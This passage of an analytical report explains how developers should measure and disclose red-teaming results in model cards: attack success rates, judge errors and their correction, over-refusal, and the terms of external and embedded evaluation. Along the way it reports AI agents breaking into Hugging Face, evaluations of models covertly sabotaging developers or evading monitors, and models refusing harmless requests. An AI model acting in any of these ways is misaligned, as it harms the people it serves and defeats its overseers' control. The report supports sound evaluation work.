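Exploratory search doesn't need a success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. If testers spend most of their time on whatever seems promising, the percentage of their messages that worked is close to meaningless.

A card should instead disclose the effort and the findings. The effort includes the person-hours spent on each harm category, the testers' relevant expertise, and their access to the model, including which version they had and whether its safeguards were on. The findings should be grouped by severity, with duplicates removed, and the card should state when they arrived. A useful entry might read:

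"Six testers, two of them former fraud investigators, spent 240 hours testing the released version with its filters on. They found 14 distinct ways to obtain a usable scam message, of which 2 were high severity, 5 moderate and 7 low. They found nine in the first 80 hours, four in the next 80 and one in the last 80."

The timing of discoveries helps readers judge how many problems remain unfound. If testers found two problems in the first 80 hours, four in the next 80 and eight in the last 80, the search clearly ended too early. A slowdown is less conclusive evidence that few problems remain, because the testers may have become tired or run out of ideas. A developer can check for this by bringing in someone new for a few days and reporting whether they find anything.

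The GPT-5 card describes a two-week test in which two outside groups looked for prompt injection weaknesses in ChatGPT's connections to other services. The groups reported 47 findings, of which OpenAI considered 10 notable. OpenAI fixed some problems before release and planned more work on others. The card doesn't report how severe the 10 notable findings were or whether the groups were still finding new weaknesses when the test ended.

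To test whether GPT-5 would help plan violent attacks, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security. They talked to GPT-5's reasoning model and the older o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). Blind comparison is a sensible way to quantify exploratory testing. The result supports the claim that GPT-5 is safer than o3, but it doesn't measure how often either model would help someone plan an attack.

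The card's total for effort is less helpful because it combines all the campaigns into "more than 5,000 hours" by over 400 outside testers and experts. That could include 2,000 hours on biological weapons or only 20, so hours for each campaign would be more useful. CyberScoop quoted the same sentence around the time of release with a figure of 9,000 hours. This may well be a correction, but a developer that revises such a number should date the change and explain it.

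## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Two developers who run the same attacks on the same model can publish quite different success rates if they define success differently, or if they share a definition but one developer's judges apply it less reliably.

### Refusals, harmful content and real help

Suppose a tester asks for a message that impersonates a bank to get a customer's password. The loosest rule counts any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. A stricter rule counts only responses with harmful content, and the strictest counts only those that would actually help someone do harm.

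| Model's reply | Any non-refusal | Harmful content | Real help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| A joke message from a pirate bank demanding doubloons | Success | Failure | Failure |
| A garbled message asking for the password, which would fool nobody | Success | Success | Failure |
| A convincing message, ready to send | Success | Success | Success |

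If these four replies were the whole test, the attack success rate would be 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the rule.

The loosest rule is popular because a simple program can apply it by searching for refusal phrases, but the search introduces further errors. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list of 37 such phrases from the paper that introduced AdvBench. The list includes the word "never", so a convincing fake message containing the line "we will never ask for your PIN" would count as a refusal.

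The strictest rule is closest to what the public cares about, but it is hard to apply. While labelling responses, Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Very few people could tell whether instructions for a biological weapon would work, and nobody should test them. A model that gives flawed instructions on one attempt might also give better ones on the next.

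Wan and colleagues' rule depends on the severity of the request. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response counts as a success if the model agrees and gives steps toward the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. This seems a sensible compromise, because missing a real success matters more when the possible harm is extreme. The model still has to attempt the task, so when it agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce, the attack counted as a failure.

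### Eight judges, one set of responses

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming language models. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the rest used a definition from earlier work or relied on their judge to decide what was harmful. The review covers academic papers, so it doesn't show how often developers' model cards have the same problem.

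To find out how much the choice of judge matters, they ran all 520 AdvBench prompts against two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two attacks. They gave the responses to eight judges that the reviewed papers had used. The first author also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks, GCG, and marked 48 as successes. The table compares those labels with the labels from five of the eight judges.

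| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes caught (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier | 6.7% | 5.8% | 45 | 20 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, given written criteria and a yes-or-no choice | 4.4% | 4.6% | 39 | 8 |

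Llama 3 appeared to resist the attack better than Llama 2 when judged by HarmBench's classifier, but worse when judged by OpenAI's tool. Human labels showed little difference between the models. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap from OpenAI's tool was statistically significant.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of harm. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to misinformation requests. Others are mistakes. The same tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that were not successful attacks according to the human labels, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

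The attack success rate also depends on the scoring cutoff. One GPT-4o judge rated each response for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

The choice of judge mattered much less for large differences. The second attack, which alters the model to suppress refusals, beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points under every judge. If a developer claims that its rate fell from 5% to 4%, the difference is small enough that it could depend on the judge.

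The human labels are also imperfect. They come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point because other people might count different attacks as successful. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, the judge's instructions and version, and any cutoff, and consider checking whether their conclusions hold under a second judge. A developer could cover all of this in a short paragraph of the model card.

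### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags as successes. If α is the true attack success rate, the rate a tester should expect to observe is:

observed ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The first term counts the real successes that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for α gives:

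α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) cites as its source.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of attacks as successful, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The true success rate is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. In 1,000 attacks, the judge would flag 30 responses, and about 20 of them would be false alarms.

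Now suppose the observed rate is still 3%, but the judge has a TPR of 0.6 and no false positives. The true rate is 0.03 / 0.6, or 5%. All 30 flagged responses are real successes, and the judge missed another 20.

Real judges make errors of about this size. On the human labels above, Llama Guard 3 has a TPR of 0.94 and an FPR of 0.02, while HarmBench's classifier has a TPR of 0.56 and an FPR of 0.006. A card that reports a 3% attack success rate without describing the judge could therefore overstate the true rate nearly threefold or understate it substantially.

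A judge's errors can also cancel out in the overall success rate. OpenAI's tool flagged 5.6% of the 1,040 responses, fairly close to the 4.6% rate based on human labels, but it caught only 13 of the 48 real successes. Agreement on the overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge classifies individual responses correctly.

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which attacks succeed exactly half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The judge's estimate of the attack success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that its true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The judge makes equally many errors on both systems, but more of its errors on the second are false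 positives, so that system looks less safe.

HarmBench's classifier shows the same problem in real data. It detected 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama 2 (77%) but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3 (38%), which is why Llama 3 looked safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack method.

Overall accuracy is an especially poor measure of a judge when successful attacks are rare. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with 95% of the human labels in the study by Wan and colleagues.

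False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never does anything harmful, but the judge has an FPR of 2% and testers try each goal 100 times. If the judge's errors are independent, it will record at least one success on about 87% of the goals. In practice, errors tend to cluster on particular goals, so the effect will usually be smaller. Still, before a developer publishes a success rate within 100 attempts, a person should confirm at least one flagged response for every goal the developer counts as achieved.

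### Validating a judge by category

To estimate a judge's TPR and FPR, people have to label a sample of responses and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. They should do this separately for each harm category, because a single TPR for all categories can hide a weakness in one of them. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of them were requests for misinformation.

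At least two people who know the subject should label each category, and the card should report how often they agree. They should not see the judge's verdicts while labelling, because the verdicts could influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films, acknowledges this risk in its own labels because the labelling form displayed the verdict.

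The judge's TPR is hard to measure when few attacks succeed. If 5% of attacks succeed, a random sample of 200 responses will contain about ten successes. If the judge catches nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from 55% to almost 100%. If it catches 45 out of 50, the interval narrows to 78% to 97%. But if only 1% of attacks succeed, finding 50 successes by random sampling requires labelling about 5,000 responses in that category.

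Failed attacks are easy to find, but the FPR must be measured very precisely when the observed rate is low. In the first worked case, an FPR of 1% would have raised the corrected rate from 1.1% to 2.2%, and an FPR of 3% would have lowered it to zero. By the rule of three, showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled failures with no false positives.

A team can save a lot of labelling by checking every response the judge flagged and only a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 responses. People check all 30 and find 12 real successes. They then label a random 300 of the other 970 and find none. With 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of the unflagged responses, or about ten, are successes. So between 1.2% and about 2.2% of all the responses are real successes, and people labelled only 330 responses to find this out.

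Running several judges makes this more effective. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges between them flagged 122 of the 1,040 responses. Those 122 must include at least 45 of the 48 labelled successes, because one judge, Llama Guard 3, missed only three.

Testers can also measure the TPR on real successes from a weaker model, where they can collect more of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates assumes the judge behaves the same on both models. The fall from 77% to 38% for HarmBench's classifier shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, so testers should also check the judge on at least a small sample from the model being tested.

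The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so when the two rates are close, small errors in the observed rate become large errors in the corrected rate. For OpenAI's tool the difference is about 0.23, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes more than four points after correction. Having too few labels also makes the correction unreliable. In the study of recommendation systems, one of the judge's error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

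*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labelling work that narrows it. If the interval is still too wide to be useful, the developer should publish the uncorrected rate with the judge's error counts, so readers can see why the developer didn't correct it.

### When a refusal is the wrong answer

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model "did the right thing" with a given input, which can mean answering. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's argument that a model could score well on a refusal test by declining every question about suicide, while failing to support anyone or direct them to human help. Anthropic counts it as a failure if a model only refuses when someone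 is in crisis.

Tests on self-harm therefore need at least three outcome categories: harmful information, refusal without any help, and an appropriate response. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes an appropriate response from its Claude models as one that shows care and points the person toward a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. Suppose 200 test conversations produce 2 harmful responses, 38 bare refusals and 160 appropriate responses. A card could correctly report an attack success rate of 1% even though the model responded appropriately in only 80% of conversations.

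Evaluators who score long conversations also have to decide whether to judge each message or the whole exchange. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from Anthropic's post in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless alone, but the full conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has another AI model play the user so that the questions respond to what the tested model wrote. It counts the whole conversation as a failure if any reply is inappropriate. Longer conversations give the model more chances to fail under this rule, so a model card should state how long they were.

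Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying for its grants, suggests at least 100 distinct test items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single messages. If 100 independent conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. That is a reasonable start for a research project, but a developer making a safety claim about suicide would need far more.

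Anthropic also recommends checking AI judges against human experts. According to Kumari, the company warns that these judges may miss harmful information, favor longer responses, or prefer models from the same developer. A judge might also rate a dangerous response as safe because the response includes a warning. The grant guidance lists a model grading "itself or its relatives" as a common flaw. Yet Anthropic says, in describing its own safeguards, that its models grade Claude's responses, with human review as a further check. This may work well if the human review is thorough, but readers can't tell without the judge's error rates.

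Anthropic's advice to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, applies well beyond self-harm. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. Suppose a developer reports that attacks on its new model succeed 2% of the time, down from 4%, and the old model refused 3% of harmless requests in the same category. If the new model refuses 15% of them, much of the improvement may have come from the model becoming more cautious about everything. If it still refuses 3%, it has probably become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, so a card should report it alongside the over-refusal rate for each category.

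The harmless prompts should be similar enough to the harmful ones that the model might refuse them by mistake. To test for over-refusal on fraud, a developer could ask for a leaflet that teaches bank customers to spot fake messages. For cybersecurity, Kumari suggests asking how an organization can protect itself against an attack. Anthropic's grant guidance also counts unnecessary hedging as over-refusal, so a judge that checks only for refusal phrases will miss some cases. Developers should run these prompts with the same filters they used to measure the attack success rate, because a filter that stops more attacks may also block more ordinary questions from customers.

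## What makes external red-teaming count

"External red-teaming" can mean that a developer paid two consultants for an afternoon or that a government institute attacked the unreleased model for a month. Outsiders can bring skills that the developer lacks, and they usually have less to lose from a bad result. But a developer can lose both advantages by choosing friendly testers, restricting what they can examine or giving them too little time. Readers therefore need to know the terms of the testing.

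### Six conditions a reader can check

| Condition | What to ask | An answer that weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | Who picked the testers, and who paid them? | The developer hired a firm that also resells its products. |
| Version and safeguards | Which version did they attack, and with which filters on? | They had only an early version. |
| Time | How many working days did they have before release? | They had four days for a broad assessment. |
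| Scope | Who chose the harms, the methods and the instructions? | The developer supplied all the prompts. |
| Publication | Could they publish without the developer's approval? | The developer wrote the only public account. |
| Effect | What did the developer change because of the findings? | Nobody outside the company knows. |

How much each condition matters depends on the outsiders' role. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes three roles: confirming the developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying missing expertise. A virologist who fills a gap in expertise can be very useful while working under the developer's direction, but someone confirming that a model is safe needs control over methods and publication, because otherwise the developer is still checking itself.

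### The main kinds of outside tester

Nonprofit evaluators have published some of the best accounts of the terms under which they tested models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risk, explains in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI gave it several versions of the model. One was supposed to represent the launch version, and another lacked the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also switched off its biological filters. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

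The launch candidate refused a task about evading the safety screening used by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The version without refusal training usually found a known method, though one that would be inconvenient in practice. Reporting only the refusal would not have shown what someone could get by defeating the model's safeguards.

SecureBio tested those safeguards after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organizations, too late to affect the decision to give them access. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly, so it rarely refused harmless requests.

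Other nonprofits cover different harms. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of the same model for strategic deception and sabotage. The assessment compared the model with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release versions. A card that says "outside experts tested the model" should name the harm each group studied, because SecureBio's work on biology and Apollo's on sabotage are not evidence about each other's subjects.

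Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, which removes one conflict of interest, but they may still depend on them for access and publicity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI worked on its o3 model with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. It gave outside assessors both early versions and final launch candidates, which is better than early versions alone. But OpenAI said it reports outsiders' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides which of those findings readers see.

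Developers also commission specialists to attack a particular product. The two-week test of GPT-5's connections to other services, described earlier, led OpenAI to fix some problems before release. The weakness is that OpenAI both provided the public account and decided which findings were notable.

Public competitions can recruit far more people than a contract usually does. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. Anyone can download and modify these open-weight models, so participants had deeper access than most paid testers get to a commercial product. OpenAI still set the scope. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) points out that the company asked for novel flaws, such as hidden deception, and put little emphasis on known harms, such as child sexual abuse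 material. Weedon also wanted OpenAI to report which findings it acted on and why. A developer can use the findings to improve later versions of an open-weight model, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

Rival developers have the technical skill to test one another and don't depend on testing fees. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, including long simulated conversations about high-stakes situations. VentureBeat reports that the reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well and that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than one of the Claude models. Anthropic argued for sharing findings because no single team can think of every useful test. That is a good reason for such exchanges, but o3 had already been released, so the results could not have affected that decision. Rivals also have an interest in finding faults in each other's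 products, and perhaps a shared interest in making the industry look responsible.

### How instructions shape the findings

Whoever controls the scope of an exercise also controls the instructions that testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, the November 2026 study mentioned earlier, reviewed 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers. Some instructions told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. Some let testers decide what counts as harmful instead of defining it for them. Testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks.

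The researchers then measured how much such differences matter. They took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AISI. They had a language model rewrite each set to focus on physical harm, psychological harm or loss of autonomy, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that type of harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named a particular poison.

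This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them by the same method. The researchers tried every prompt on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, and the same AI judge scored every result.

The broadest and narrowest instructions produced higher attack success rates than those in between. Short and long instructions also had higher success rates than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher for instructions that included examples and lower for those that defined the harm. The same patterns appeared with a more advanced model as attacker and target.

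The finding on level of detail is more convincing because the researchers varied the detail deliberately. They only recorded length, examples and definitions as these occurred in versions of five templates, so other features of the templates could explain those differences. Also, the attackers were language models, and human experts might follow their instructions less closely or get bored with them.

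Even so, a developer that writes the testers' instructions can unintentionally lower the measured attack success rate without changing the testers' report. The study concludes that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without seeing the instructions. That seems right for a success rate or a search that found no failures, but it is too strong for a failure that others can reproduce.

### Time, money and bargaining power

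Evaluators describe an unequal relationship with developers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

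For example, OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio test its 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for five business days. Under a standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days. We know this because SecureBio published it. The statement "SecureBio assessed the model" in a model card would have been true without disclosing any of these limits.

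Evaluators that take no fees can still depend on developers. METR, a nonprofit, says it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it has also disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may reasonably worry about losing access to the next model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks have also questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff.

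Developers' control over their employees also affects what outsiders can learn. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in the autumn of 2026, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would limit what evaluators can learn from staff, whatever the reason for the firings.

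Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common AI Assessment Fund, to which leading developers would contribute so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing. Pooled funding would help with payment, but developers would still decide who gets access to the unreleased model, unless a law or contract took that choice away.

### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

Evaluators have begun to write down the terms they consider acceptable. AEF-1, the standard SecureBio cited for its 20 days, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. It sets minimum working conditions and includes questions about conflicts of interest.

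SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and another without safeguards. It discloses any funding and refuses money that depends on the results. A developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from its public report but can't remove unfavorable findings. If SecureBio withholds anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares scores on those with scores on the rest, to detect models that have learned the answers.

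In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter with a shorter list of conditions. The signatories wrote that an evaluator embedded in a company should not be owned or governed by an AI developer, do other significant business with one, or accept any reward that depends on its findings. These conditions are easy to check, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still have only four days with the model.

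Brundage and colleagues address how much confidence an audit can justify. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how far auditors have to trust the company:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for the most capable models.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
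- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes. It isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible either.

If AAL-1 is the best that current practice achieves, an external red-teaming claim in an ordinary model card supports AAL-1 at most. A few days of testing with access only to the public product probably doesn't meet even AAL-1.

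Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI helped write the paper, and these organizations would benefit from more demand for auditing. But they also have direct experience of where access falls short, and the proposals seem reasonable on their merits.

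### What the embedded-evaluator pledges have produced

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. In principle this would solve several problems, because evaluators could watch a model develop over months and ask staff about it, rather than receive a nearly finished version shortly before release.

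Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledges that many details are unsettled and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or report.

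Accenture is an odd choice if the aim is independence. It already has a separate business deal with Anthropic to promote companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools, which appears to break the researchers' condition about other significant business. Anthropic is also paying directly for the evaluation. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and it was in talks with METR about work that METR would fund itself. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators.

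OpenAI did not announce agreements with four organizations until November 16. The table combines the company's description with terms that the assessors disclosed or the press reported.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
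| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff it can consult |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing the model's internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

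Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are more detailed than most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a decent compromise, since readers will at least know that something is missing.

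The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz considers all four organizations credible and is glad the work is happening, but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge, which seems fair.

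By the end of November, the OpenAI pledge had produced agreements but no reports, because the assessors had only just begun. The reports may also contain little information about the attack success rates in a model card. OpenAI says this first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so outsiders would still have to attack the public product to test whether it helps people commit fraud.

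### Knowledge, security and capacity

Some people doubt that outsiders know a system well enough to test it properly, and short visits do make this a problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was overconfident.

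The investigators needed more time and people, which is a reason to improve external testing rather than abandon it. Developers can share what they know without taking control of the testing, as OpenAI did when it advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving companies a formal chance to correct factual errors before publication, as long as the companies can't influence the conclusions.

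Access also creates a security risk, most obviously with a model that has no safeguards, because a thief who obtained a copy could do more with it than with the public product. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or by letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols. The problem isn't new, since companies already share secrets with financial auditors and the security firms they pay to break into their systems.

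Security can also justify delaying publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems they find before the findings become public. This is sensible for a working attack, provided the delay has an end date. Security doesn't justify omitting how long the testers had or who paid them.

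The shortage of evaluators is the hardest objection to answer. A few small organizations, most of them nonprofits, can't examine every release from every developer in depth. Funding is arriving, but specialists in virology or cybersecurity take years to train. UK AISI (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes has completed its first best-practice document for outside evaluators. Such guidance may help newer groups reach a useful standard sooner.

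For now, developers will have to ration outside testing. The extreme harms in a coverage plan and releases that add new capabilities or tools should come first. For a minor update, a developer could rely on its own tests and state in the card which earlier version outsiders examined. That would be more informative than a week of hurried external testing of everything.

### A minimum disclosure

For each outside group, a card should answer the six questions in the table at the start of this section and link to the group's own report if there is one. It should also give the number of working days rather than the dates alone, and include the testers' instructions, with dangerous details removed where necessary. If the group found nothing, the card should describe how hard it looked. An adequate entry for a fictional developer might read:

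"We chose a nonprofit evaluator and did not pay it. It tested the release candidate for biological risk for 20 business days, finishing two weeks before launch. It had one version with our filters on and one with no filters or refusal training. It chose its own methods and wrote its own instructions, which appear in its report. We could remove confidential details from that report but not findings. The evaluator found two ways past our filters. We fixed one before launch but have not yet fixed the other."

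This information fits in a short paragraph, and the developer already has it. If the evaluator has agreed to keep its conclusions confidential, the developer should say so and should not cite the work as evidence that the model is safe. If no outsider tested a category, the entry needs only one sentence: "Only our own staff tested this category."

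## Reporting attack success rates by harm category

A single attack success rate for all harms is the shortest summary of the test results, but it depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the model.

### What an average hides

A pooled rate of 1% can hide a category in which attacks often succeed, even when it is reported with a confidence interval. If 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the pooled rate is 0.5% to 1.8%. But if 8 of those 10 successes came from a category of 50 fraud prompts, the success rate for fraud is 16%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 29%.

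Pooling causes more trouble when a developer compares two versions of a model. In this invented example, the team tests 1,000 prompts each time but changes the mix:

| | Hate speech | Fraud | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8 of 800 (1%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
| Version 2 | 19 of 950 (2%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 31 of 1,000 (3.1%) |

The pooled rate fell by about a third even though the rate rose in both categories, an example of Simpson's paradox. The rise for fraud could easily be chance, with only 50 prompts in the second test, but nothing in the table suggests that the model improved. This can happen without any intent to mislead. Hate speech prompts are quick to write and fraud prompts may need an expert to score, so a team in a hurry could drift toward hate speech.

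A developer that wants one number to track over time can give each harm category a fixed weight. With weights of 80% for hate speech and 20% for fraud, the combined rate rises from 4.8% to 6.4%. Epidemiologists make the same adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations. The adjusted figure is still an average, so the developer should report it alongside the category rates.

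If the mix of harm categories in a test matches the mix in the requests users send, the pooled attack success rate estimates how often harmful requests to the product succeed. However, it still gives an insult the same weight as help with a biological weapon.

### What goes in a reporting row

The alternative is a table with one row per harm category. A complete row has about ten fields, most of them a few words long.

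The entry for each harm category starts with its definition and severity rating. The definition should state what counts as a successful attack. The severity rating should come with the maximum attack success rate the developer set as its target before testing. The entry then gives the number of distinct attack goals and the number of wordings the testers tried for each.

The row then gives the number of attempts per goal and the number of successes, both as counts. Readers can calculate a percentage and an interval from counts but can't recover the counts from a rounded percentage. Kaur adds that successes and trials must be in the same unit.

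Each row needs a one-shot ASR and an ASR within some larger number of attempts, both with intervals. Testers usually make repeated attempts at only a sample of the goals, so each rate needs its own denominator.

The developer should report attack success rates with safeguards on and off. A high rate with safeguards off shows that the attack works and that the judge can recognize a success, which makes a low rate with safeguards on much more convincing.

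The row should give the share of real successes the judge catches in that category and the judge's share of false alarms, or note that people confirmed every success. It should also identify the testers as staff, contractors or independent outsiders, link to any report they published, and include the number of harmless requests the model refused.

The exact model version and test dates let readers check whether the developer changed anything after testing. The last item is a sentence stating the claim that the result supports. Putting it next to the numbers makes it harder for both writers and readers to exaggerate the result.

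### Four invented rows

The table below contains invented data for a fictional assistant released as version 4.2. Rows are shown as columns so that the table fits. A person confirmed every successful attack. The percentages in brackets are exact two-sided 95% confidence intervals.

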